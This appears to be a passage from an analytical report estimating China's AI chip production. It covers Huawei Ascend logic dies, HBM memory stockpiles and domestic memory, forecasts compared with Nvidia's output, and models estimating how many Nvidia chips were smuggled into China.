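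SMIC probably made some of the dies, since the Financial Times' sources were describing yields on a working production line. But according to the committee's letter, the analysis company TechInsights took apart 910Cs in October 2025 and found that TSMC had made the logic dies. A few samples can't show where all the dies came from. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of Huawei's 910B and 910C dies. He points out that the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, is less powerful than the 910C.

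### How many Ascends did Huawei make in 2025?

The lowest estimate came from the US government. In early June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). The figure can't include smartphone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year.

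Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, was more specific at a House subcommittee hearing on the agency's budget on 12 June. He said Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). He gave an upper limit, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". Kessler's statement does not make clear whether the limit included chips with TSMC dies. His prepared testimony for a July 2026 hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), gives no newer figure.

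Epoch AI suggests that the 200,000 figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Taken literally, that definition would exclude almost all 910Cs, because Chinese factories were making very little high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The figure more plausibly counts chips with logic dies made by SMIC, whatever memory they used.

The figure of 400,000 chips comes from Huawei's production plan for 2025, which the Financial Times reported as 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. In December, McGuire treated 400,000 as the top of the public estimates and used it for his main scenario, but he assumed that every chip was a 910C. Because a 910C has two logic dies and a 910B has one, his scenario includes 800,000 dies, compared with 500,000 in the original plan.

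Higher estimates were already public by then. In April, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to deliver more than 800,000 Ascends in 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). Patel and colleagues published their estimate of 805,000 in September. McGuire attributes a much lower estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis. He may have mixed up the years, because Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese-made memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

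| 2025 estimate | Chips | Logic dies in those chips | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Reuters | At most 200,000 | At most 400,000 | Production capacity |
| Financial Times, in Tsai and Li | 400,000 | 500,000 | Huawei's plan |
| McGuire | 400,000 | 800,000 | Assumed output, all 910Cs |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 700,000 | 1.05 million | Analysts' estimate, half 910Bs and half 910Cs |
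| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 1.46 million | Shipments, with dies from TSMC and SMIC |

The TSMC dies can explain most of the gap between 200,000 and 805,000. If Huawei made 200,000 910Cs with SMIC dies in 2025 and the other 605,000 Ascends with TSMC dies, it would have used about 1.3 million dies from the stockpile, including packaging losses. If all the 2024 chips also had TSMC dies, they would have used another 0.7 million, leaving 0.9 million for 2026. That would last about six months at the 2025 production rate, which fits Patel and colleagues' September forecast that the stockpile would run out within nine months.

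The two estimates don't contradict each other if one counts SMIC-made chips and the other counts everything Huawei shipped, though this doesn't prove that both are right. Blablová and Rahman estimate that the stockpile held over 2 million TSMC dies. If it held about that many, it would have been nearly empty by the end of 2025.

For a compute stock, 805,000 is the better starting point, because a chip adds the same computing power no matter who made its dies. Epoch AI settled on a similar total of about 800,000, but it relied heavily on SemiAnalysis, whose estimate it considered more detailed than the others, so its total isn't independent confirmation. Using 200,000 instead would remove around 400,000 H100e, about a third of the combined total for legal imports and Huawei's chips. The lower figure is more useful for judging how much China can make without TSMC.

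Confusing dies with chips can cause similar errors in forecasts. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, as The Japan Times reported. That would be enough for up to 1.6 million chips with one die each, or 800,000 with two.

### Did Huawei run short of logic dies?

Patel and colleagues argue that by the end of 2025 memory had replaced SMIC as the limit on Huawei's chip production. They estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines (7 nanometers and below) by then, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. According to TrendForce, SMIC's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million wafers a month, measured in 200-millimeter wafers. That equals about 470,000 wafers of 300 millimeters, so the advanced lines would make up roughly a tenth of SMIC's capacity.

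If these capacity figures are right, the argument holds even at low yields. To replace all the dies in the 805,000 Ascends, including those lost in packaging, SMIC would need about 10,700 wafers a month at an 18% yield, or 24% of its advanced capacity. At a 40% yield, it would need 4,700, or 11%. The year-end capacity overstates what SMIC had earlier in 2025 but is a fair guide to what it could produce in 2026.

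Patel and colleagues' report also overstates output when it puts production from at most 20,000 wafers a month at "millions of Ascend die per month". Even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers would produce only 1.6 million 910C dies, so they probably meant millions a year. Their estimate of how many Ascends Huawei could have made in 2025 with enough memory is about 1.5 million in one place and 1.175 million in another.

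SMIC's advanced lines also make Huawei's Kirin phone processors. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, ten million Kirins need about as many wafers as 176,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues think Huawei could cut its phone production to make room, because other Chinese phone companies can still buy processors made by TSMC. The switch may be technically easy, but Huawei would give up a large business.

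The best evidence against them is that Chinese companies are competing for SMIC's advanced capacity. The House committee's letter cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing this capacity to give Huawei priority. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) still described manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices, but this is weaker evidence because the figure covers the whole company, and most of its capacity is for older kinds of chips.

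These reports are consistent with Huawei having enough logic dies and its competitors having too few, which rationing in Huawei's favor would produce. If so, an estimator could calculate Huawei's output from memory supply but would need each smaller designer's share of SMIC's wafers to estimate the rest of China's production.

New factories could ease the shortage. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026, whereas Patel and colleagues expected a one-third increase. It also described three plants intended for Huawei that could together exceed SMIC's existing output, according to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*. Huawei denied planning its own plants. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has also reportedly started making 7-nanometer chips. An estimate based only on SMIC's wafers could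 therefore become too low, although new production lines usually start with poor yields.

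## Chinese chip production: memory supply and stored memory

An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so a manufacturer can finish only as many chips as the scarcer part allows:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would have enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but enough Chinese-made HBM for at most 300,000. By those estimates, another million logic dies would not increase Huawei's output, while another million HBM stacks would add 100,000 chips at a packaging yield of 80%.

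China's negotiators apparently saw memory as the bottleneck too. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks China asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or chipmaking machines.

### The stockpile from 2024

The US government announced export controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Chinese buyers had expected the controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them in that last month, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

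Epoch AI uses this total to work out how many 910Cs Huawei could still make from stored memory in 2026:

1. Chinese companies stored 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, and Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. The finished chips contain 6.08 million stacks.
3. Only 80% of packages work, so making those chips used up 7.6 million stacks.
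4. That leaves 2.8 million stacks. With packaging losses, each finished 910C uses up ten, so the remainder is enough for 280,000 chips.

The same calculation fits in one line:

910Cs in 2026 = (stacks stored × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Epoch AI's value | Alternative | 910Cs possible in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
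| All as above | – | – | 280,000 |
| Stacks stored | 13 million | 10 million | 40,000 |
| Stacks stored | 13 million | 11.4 million (Samsung's only) | 152,000 |
| Huawei's share | 80% | 70% | 150,000 |
| Huawei's share | 80% | 90% | 410,000 |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 70% | 150,000 |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 90% | 410,000 |
| 910Cs already made | 610,000 | 653,000 | 237,000 |
| 910Cs already made | 610,000 | 300,000 | 590,000 |

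The result is so sensitive because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If the stockpile was 10% bigger than Epoch AI estimates, the estimated number of 910Cs rises by 37%.

The uncertainty is much less serious for a compute stock than the table suggests. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's share of the stored memory was enough for about 1.04 million 910Cs. If Huawei made fewer in 2025, it had more memory left for 2026, so the total at the end of 2026 would be the same. A 910B uses half as much memory as a 910C and has a little under half the computing power, so the mix of the two hardly affects the total. Huawei's share also matters less for a national total, because the stacks it didn't get went to other Chinese designers. The main remaining uncertainties are the size of the stockpile and the packaging yield, and a 10% error in either changes the total by only 10%.

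The Japan Times, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025 and 900,000 over the two years. Epoch AI's figures, 610,000 already made and 280,000 to come, add up to 890,000. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of two for 2025, but their totals are almost the same. This is only a partial check, because the 2026 figure was a plan and Epoch AI's 610,000 includes some chips from late 2024.

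Patel and colleagues say that 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. This figure is 13 million divided by eight stacks per chip. It is an upper limit because it assumes that no package fails and that every stack goes to Huawei.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI adds 150,000 910Cs to its 280,000 because it thinks Huawei used some smuggled HBM in 2025 and so saved part of its stockpile. The 150,000 is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled memory from the published monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sent restricted memory to China. It treats their revenue above the usual level as income from smuggling, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumes 80% of the resulting memory went to Huawei.

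A total of 150,000 chips implies about 30 million gigabytes of memory and, at $15 per gigabyte, $450 million of extra revenue. At $30 per gigabyte, the same revenue would imply only 75,000 chips. A higher price is quite plausible. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. Some of the extra revenue may also have come from legal sales.

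In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that this route had closed, since the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but that others might exist. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

### HBM made in China

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies, so CXMT can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM if it gets the extra equipment for stacking and connecting the dies. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, puts CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafers started per month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller company, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much.

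Epoch AI treats each monthly wafer figure as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of the year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Most of the wafers for 2026's chips therefore started when CXMT's rate was still low. These two adjustments cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate to a quarter of what multiplying 30,000 wafers by twelve would give, which leaves enough Chinese HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs.

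Even this is probably too many for 2026. In late October, Reuters' sources said that only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E, its most advanced kind, was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. They expected limited production to begin within two months. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already reported production in small quantities. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The 240,000 chips would need about 1.2 million stacks, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of volume production.

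CXMT may be making more of an older kind of HBM that would be adequate for the 950DT. Downing also reports that Huawei is shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier, so some company must be producing it. But the 950DT was not due until the last quarter of the year, and Epoch AI's total for it is 320,000 chips, including those with smuggled memory.

The estimate also depends on the height of the stacks. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes the smaller version because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce stacks of eight dies than of twelve. If Huawei built the larger version, the same memory would be enough for only 160,000 chips. Taller stacks also fail more often, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 84% of layers work, about 25% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with about 12% of twelve-layer stacks.

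CXMT has a commercial reason to go slowly on HBM. It reported revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) for the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's chief executive credited extra capacity and higher DRAM prices during a shortage. An HBM wafer that mostly ends up as scrap takes the place of an ordinary DRAM wafer that would sell easily. CXMT could still choose to lose money on HBM, especially if the government wanted it to, and its decision to start production at such low yields suggests it is willing to.

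### Cambricon and other buyers of memory

Huawei has to share this memory with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu, Alibaba and others. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028. If Huawei's share in 2026 were 60%, Chinese HBM would support just under 200,000 950DTs instead of 240,000. China's total would fall by less, because its other designers would make more chips.

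Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production. It expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, so the whole country would produce about 1.1 million.

The smaller designers seem to be short of parts. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder for them to expand production. Popa (2026) adds in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

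Cambricon's accounts show that it has been buying heavily. 可 (2026), in *明年芯片出货超100万颗*, reports that its inventory rose from 4.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.7 billion in September 2026, and its advance payments to suppliers from 0.7 billion to 3.0 billion. Cambricon also wrote off about 500 million yuan of inventory value, mainly because raw materials it had stockpiled were getting old. A company with plenty of one part but too little of another would accumulate old stock like this, but weak demand for a particular chip could also cause it.

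### Why forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of six

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output range from 250,000 chips to 1.5 million, or 2 million if McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario is included. The table converts them to H100-equivalents with the factors used earlier, 0.79 for a 910C and 0.51 for a 950.

| Forecast | Made in | Basis | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2 million Chinese-made HBM stacks | 250,000–300,000 | 0.20–0.24 million |
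| McGuire, main scenario | December 2025 | Assumed growth, half 910Cs and half 950s | 1 million | 0.65 million |
| McGuire, aggressive scenario | December 2025 | Double the main scenario | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Erich Grunewald | Early 2026 | 7 million HBM stacks | 590,000 | 0.47 million, if all were 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | HBM from all sources, plus chips with other memory | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |

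McGuire assumed that production would keep growing from his 2025 figure, rather than counting parts. The other three forecasts start from memory supply and differ mainly in which memory they include. Epoch AI's total breaks down as follows.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stored in 2024, or saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
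| Ascend 950DT | Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Counting only chips that use Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 is slightly below the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues expected a year earlier. Almost the whole gap between the overall estimates comes from stockpiled foreign memory, which Patel and colleagues left out of their figure. They expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI thinks there was enough left for several hundred thousand chips.

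Grunewald's total of 7 million stacks is fairly close to Epoch AI's implied 5.9 million, but he gets 590,000 HBM chips from his stacks and Epoch AI gets 750,000. This is partly because chip designs differ, with a 950DT needing only four larger stacks and a 910C needing eight. Counting memory in gigabytes avoids this problem.

### The 950PR

Half of the chips in Epoch AI's count are 950PRs, which probably use something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. Huawei describes the memory as its own design and hasn't said who makes it. Epoch AI infers the type from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and from CXMT's production, which included plenty of LPDDR at the start of 2026 but very little HBM. HBM also seems unlikely because all 750,000 chips would need about 120 million gigabytes of it, including packaging losses, which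 is more than all the HBM in Epoch AI's count for the year.

Patel and colleagues considered this option in 2025 but dismissed it because slower memory would not suit leading language models or serving them at scale. Huawei got around the objection by designing the 950PR for prefill, where memory speed matters less. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar specifications, so the design isn't just a last resort.

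The 750,000 figure is a plan, not a count of finished chips. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported it in March, citing two insiders who expected mass production to start in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. On that schedule, Huawei would have to ship most of the 750,000 in six months, or up to 125,000 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that even this number was expected to fall short of demand, so weak demand is unlikely to limit shipments. If Huawei shipped only half that number, Epoch AI's total would fall to about 1.1 million chips, or 690,000 H100e.

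Epoch AI notes that its figure of 1.5 million closely matches the number of Ascends that Huawei expected to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The match is only mildly reassuring, because both numbers rest at least partly on Huawei's expectations. Bloomberg's 1.6 million counts dies, so it is also worth checking that the Journal's figure counts finished chips.

Logic supply probably allows this many. At the yields in Epoch AI's illustration, SMIC would need about 4,500 wafers a month for the 950s and, if no TSMC dies were left, another 6,300 for the 910Cs. Together, these are 18% of the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced lines to handle in 2026. But Tom's Hardware describes SMIC's goal of 100,000 wafers a month as a fivefold increase, which implies a starting point of 20,000. If capacity were still at that level, Huawei would need more than half of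 it, and logic might be nearly as scarce as memory.

### 1.5 million chips compared with Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chip count nearly doubles, from 800,000 in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The chips' total computing power grows by only about 55%, because most of the new chips are 950s, which are weaker than the 910C.

Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips would equal 23 million H100e. Huawei's would equal 880,000 H100e, which is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's intervals. Excluding every 950DT with Chinese-made HBM, on the grounds that CXMT has started too late, would lower the estimate from just under 4% to 3.3%.

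This is also why a forecast can be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips without much changing the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire's aggressive scenario has a third more chips than Epoch AI's estimate, and he puts that total at about 4% of Nvidia's output.

### Output in 2027, 2028 and 2030

The stored memory should run out by the end of 2026, ending production of the 910Cs that supply 340,000 of the 880,000 H100e. Chips using Chinese HBM might only just make up for that loss in 2027. If CXMT increased its HBM wafers steadily between SemiAnalysis's year-end figures, about 3.5 times as many would go into chips finished in 2027 as in 2026. If Huawei's share also fell to 70% and yields stayed the same, the number of 950DTs would rise from 240,000 to about 780,000, adding about 270,000 H100e. Huawei's output would then be slightly lower than in 2026 unless yields improved, it made more 950PRs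 or it moved to a better chip. All of these are likely to some extent, so the best forecast is neither a fall nor another doubling.

| Scenario | Year | Huawei's output (H100e a year) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM only, Epoch AI | 2026 | 0.12 million | 0.5% |
| All sources of memory, Epoch AI | 2026 | 0.88 million | Just under 4% |
| McGuire, main scenario | 2027 | 1.0 million | 1% |
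| McGuire, aggressive scenario | 2027 | 2.0 million | 2% |
| Chinese HBM only, Epoch AI | 2028 | About 1 million | 1% |
| With ten times as much smuggled HBM, Epoch AI | 2028 | 11 million | 11% |
| Optimistic Chinese expansion, Epoch AI | 2030 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The "Chinese HBM only" figure for 2026 leaves out the 950PR, even though CXMT could make that chip's memory too. Counting all Chinese-made memory would raise the figure from 120,000 to about 500,000 H100e, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

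The smuggling scenario is meant to show how far smuggling could go, not to forecast it. In 2028, Huawei would have to obtain ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. The smuggled HBM would be about 13 times the entire 2024 stockpile, an amount Epoch AI itself calls implausible. By the same arithmetic, a second stockpile the size of the first would add around 800,000 H100e, nearly doubling Huawei's 2028 output but leaving it at about 2% of Nvidia's.

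For 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Some published estimates expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month, which would reduce the result to between 8 and 13 million H100e. The calculation also depends on the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei keeps doubling performance with each generation. It describes this estimate as far rougher than its others. It compares the result with Nvidia's 2028 output because it has no estimate for Nvidia in 2030, when Huawei's share would presumably be lower.

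After 2026, memory is no longer Huawei's only major constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. More memory would still help Huawei, but each gigabyte would support much less computing than it does in an Nvidia chip.

### The case for faster growth

Forecasters have already underestimated Huawei once. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They were right that HBM would be short, but Huawei designed a chip that didn't need it. The minimum rule works only while the list of parts is fixed, and a company with a strong reason to change the list may be able to do so.

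Huawei could do the same again on a larger scale. If it made 2 million chips like the 950PR in 2028, in addition to those with Chinese HBM, it would add about 1 million H100e and double its output. At Epoch AI's illustrative yields, SMIC would need about 8,300 wafers a month, roughly a tenth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues expect it to have in 2027. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published roadmap that it would keep using slower memory. But AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the next generation will also come in two versions, a 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third. If "PR" again indicates the version with slower memory, Huawei does plan to keep using it.

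Huawei has also sped up its roadmap. The Ascend 960 was due at the end of 2027, but Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version will now arrive three quarters early. Huawei aims to double performance with each generation, so a 960 should be worth about 1 H100e. McGuire's 2027 scenarios include only 950s, and if half of those chips were 960s, his totals would rise by 50%.

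This is weaker evidence for total output than for the quality of each chip. Huawei will make the 960 with the same manufacturing process as the 950, so most of the extra performance has to come from more silicon per chip, and the chip will probably need more memory too. A fixed supply of parts would then make fewer chips. A launch date is also weak evidence of volume, and according to Peddie, Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not meet demand.

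Cambricon's plans point to rapid growth from 2027. Yicai's *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍* (2026) reports that the company is targeting at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026 to 2028. Its target for 2026 is 13.5 billion, so it would have to average about 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, more than three times the 2026 target. Part of that increase could come from higher prices. Investors have discussed more than 1 million chips for 2027, but Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, said in October that the company had never given anyone such a number.

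Evidence on actual shipments in late 2026 is limited. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) quotes Huawei's Eric Xu as saying that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. This is probably true, but Nvidia's legal sales there were close to zero for much of the year, so Huawei could have outsold it without increasing production. The price rises at Huawei and its competitors are more informative. They are consistent with demand growing faster than memory supply, and they don't support the idea that memory has already stopped limiting output.

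## Estimating smuggled chips

Researchers estimate the number of smuggled chips from known cases and a guess at how many cases remain undetected. ChinaTalk's central estimate is that 452,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's is 660,000 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Both estimates count only finished chips that physically entered China, so they exclude smuggled memory and the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

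Epoch AI built two models to estimate chip smuggling into China. The diversion model starts with chips that reportedly left legal supply chains, and the resale model starts with the people selling banned chips in China. Both models estimate the same quantity, so their results should roughly agree.

### The alleged cases

Epoch AI collected allegations of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of these allegations in court.

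| Case | Chips | H100e | Share the model treats as reaching China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | Half to all |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | None to all |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Range not given |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

The two largest cases make up almost 90% of the compute, so the estimate depends heavily on how strong the evidence is for each.

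US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, in April and May 2025, but another passage alleges that most of the servers did. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with hardware in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's inspectors had cataloged about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are.

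Some of the missing chips may never have left Malaysia. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports Jensen Huang's testimony that some of Megaspeed's equipment stayed in boxes before deployment. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg for Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025. If the 136,000 includes those chips, inspectors may have come too early to see them, which would explain about a third of the gap.

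Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had underreported Megaspeed's purchases through hardware partners to US officials by 50,000 chips. If these are the same 50,000, Nvidia's inspectors could have found every chip on their list and still missed the rest. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found there.

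### From known cases to a total

The diversion model reduces the alleged total to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, and then scales it up to allow for undetected smuggling:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate and reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that has come to light. A rough calculation counts three quarters of the Supermicro compute and half of Megaspeed's, which are the midpoints of their ranges, and, for simplicity, all of the compute in the smaller cases. The total is about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000.

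| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Errors in the detection rate change the total most when the rate is low. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% removes about 765,000 H100e from the total, but raising it from 70% to 80% removes only 27,000.

Epoch AI based its central detection rate of about 25% partly on estimated rates for other crimes (25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier sales too. The argument is reasonable, but the number is still a guess, because nobody has published a check on exported AI chips like the random audits that tax authorities can use to find out how much evasion they usually miss.

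The model also applies a single detection rate to every case, although large schemes are probably easier to notice. If investigators had found half of the compute in schemes as large as the two biggest but only a tenth of the rest, the total would be about 500,000 H100e, nearly half of it from smaller schemes.

The Megaspeed case alone could change the estimate substantially. At a 25% detection rate, the total would be 430,000 H100e if all of Megaspeed's missing chips were still in Malaysia and 790,000 if all had gone to China. Counting half of Megaspeed's chips, and only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that the indictment explicitly places in China, would give about 370,000.

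Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80% with a median of 25% in the main text and 10 to 60% with a median of 24.5% in a footnote. The 25% median fits the footnote's range. In a lognormal distribution, which is often used for quantities like this, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends, which is 24.5% for 10 and 60 but 28% for 10 and 80. The published results, however, fit the main text's range better.

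| | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rough calculation with 10–60% | 620,000 | 235,000–1.7 million |
| Rough calculation with 10–80% | 540,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI's diversion model | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |

The model therefore probably used 80% as the upper end, and the median of about 25% may be left over from an earlier version. This inference relies on a rough calculation, which assumes that every value within a large case's range is equally likely and that all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. The choice changes the median by about 80,000 H100e, which is small compared with the interval.

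### Counting sellers in China

The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the amount each one sells, and then allows for chips that bypass them:

smuggled chips = vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024. The Wall Street Journal had reported more than 70 distributors, though its reporters spoke to only 25, and the New York Times had reported nearly 100 stores, though its reporters spoke to only 11. Epoch AI's range for sales per vendor is far wider, from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It thinks vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips, with a 90% interval from 57% to 96%. Vendors can look for customers fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips, but journalists have a much harder time finding companies that arrange their own imports.

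For 2024, the middle of these ranges is about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or roughly 145,000 chips in total after the adjustment. But a few very large sellers would raise the average well above 1,600. If sales follow a lognormal distribution, the average vendor sells about 2,700 chips, and the total is nearly 250,000.

There is some evidence of such large sellers. According to Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, reporters from The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One reported order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, the eight networks would have sold a combined total of at least 16,000 chips.

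The width of the interval depends on whether errors in the sales estimates for different vendors are correlated. Treating the errors as independent would make the total look far too precise, because overestimates and underestimates would mostly cancel out, while applying the same error to every vendor would prevent any cancellation. Epoch AI assumes that vendors share a market-wide error but also vary individually.

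The evidence for 2025 is thinner. Fewer reports counted vendors, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of vendors to 20 to 200. The best new figure came from the Financial Times, which reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China between April and July, while H20 sales were banned. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that rate would be 176,000 H100e, well below Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 for 2025, but the Financial Times figure is a minimum.

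### How averaging changes the result

The resale model's median is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging them. It gave the diversion model more weight because indictments contain specific quantities.

The combined median of 660,000 is surprisingly high, since any average of 530,000 and 700,000 that gives more weight to the lower number should be below 615,000. The median is higher because both distributions have a long tail of high values.

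As a simplified example, suppose each model gives equal chances to 200,000, 500,000 and 1.6 million, so both medians are 500,000. Drawing one value from each model gives nine equally likely pairs. The median of their averages is 900,000, because one high draw pulls an average far above 500,000. The combined interval is also narrower, because extreme values become rarer. The chance of 1.6 million, for instance, falls from one in three to one in nine, since both models have to draw it.

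Epoch AI's report doesn't state the weights. Weights of 60% for diversion and 40% for resale come very close to reproducing its result.
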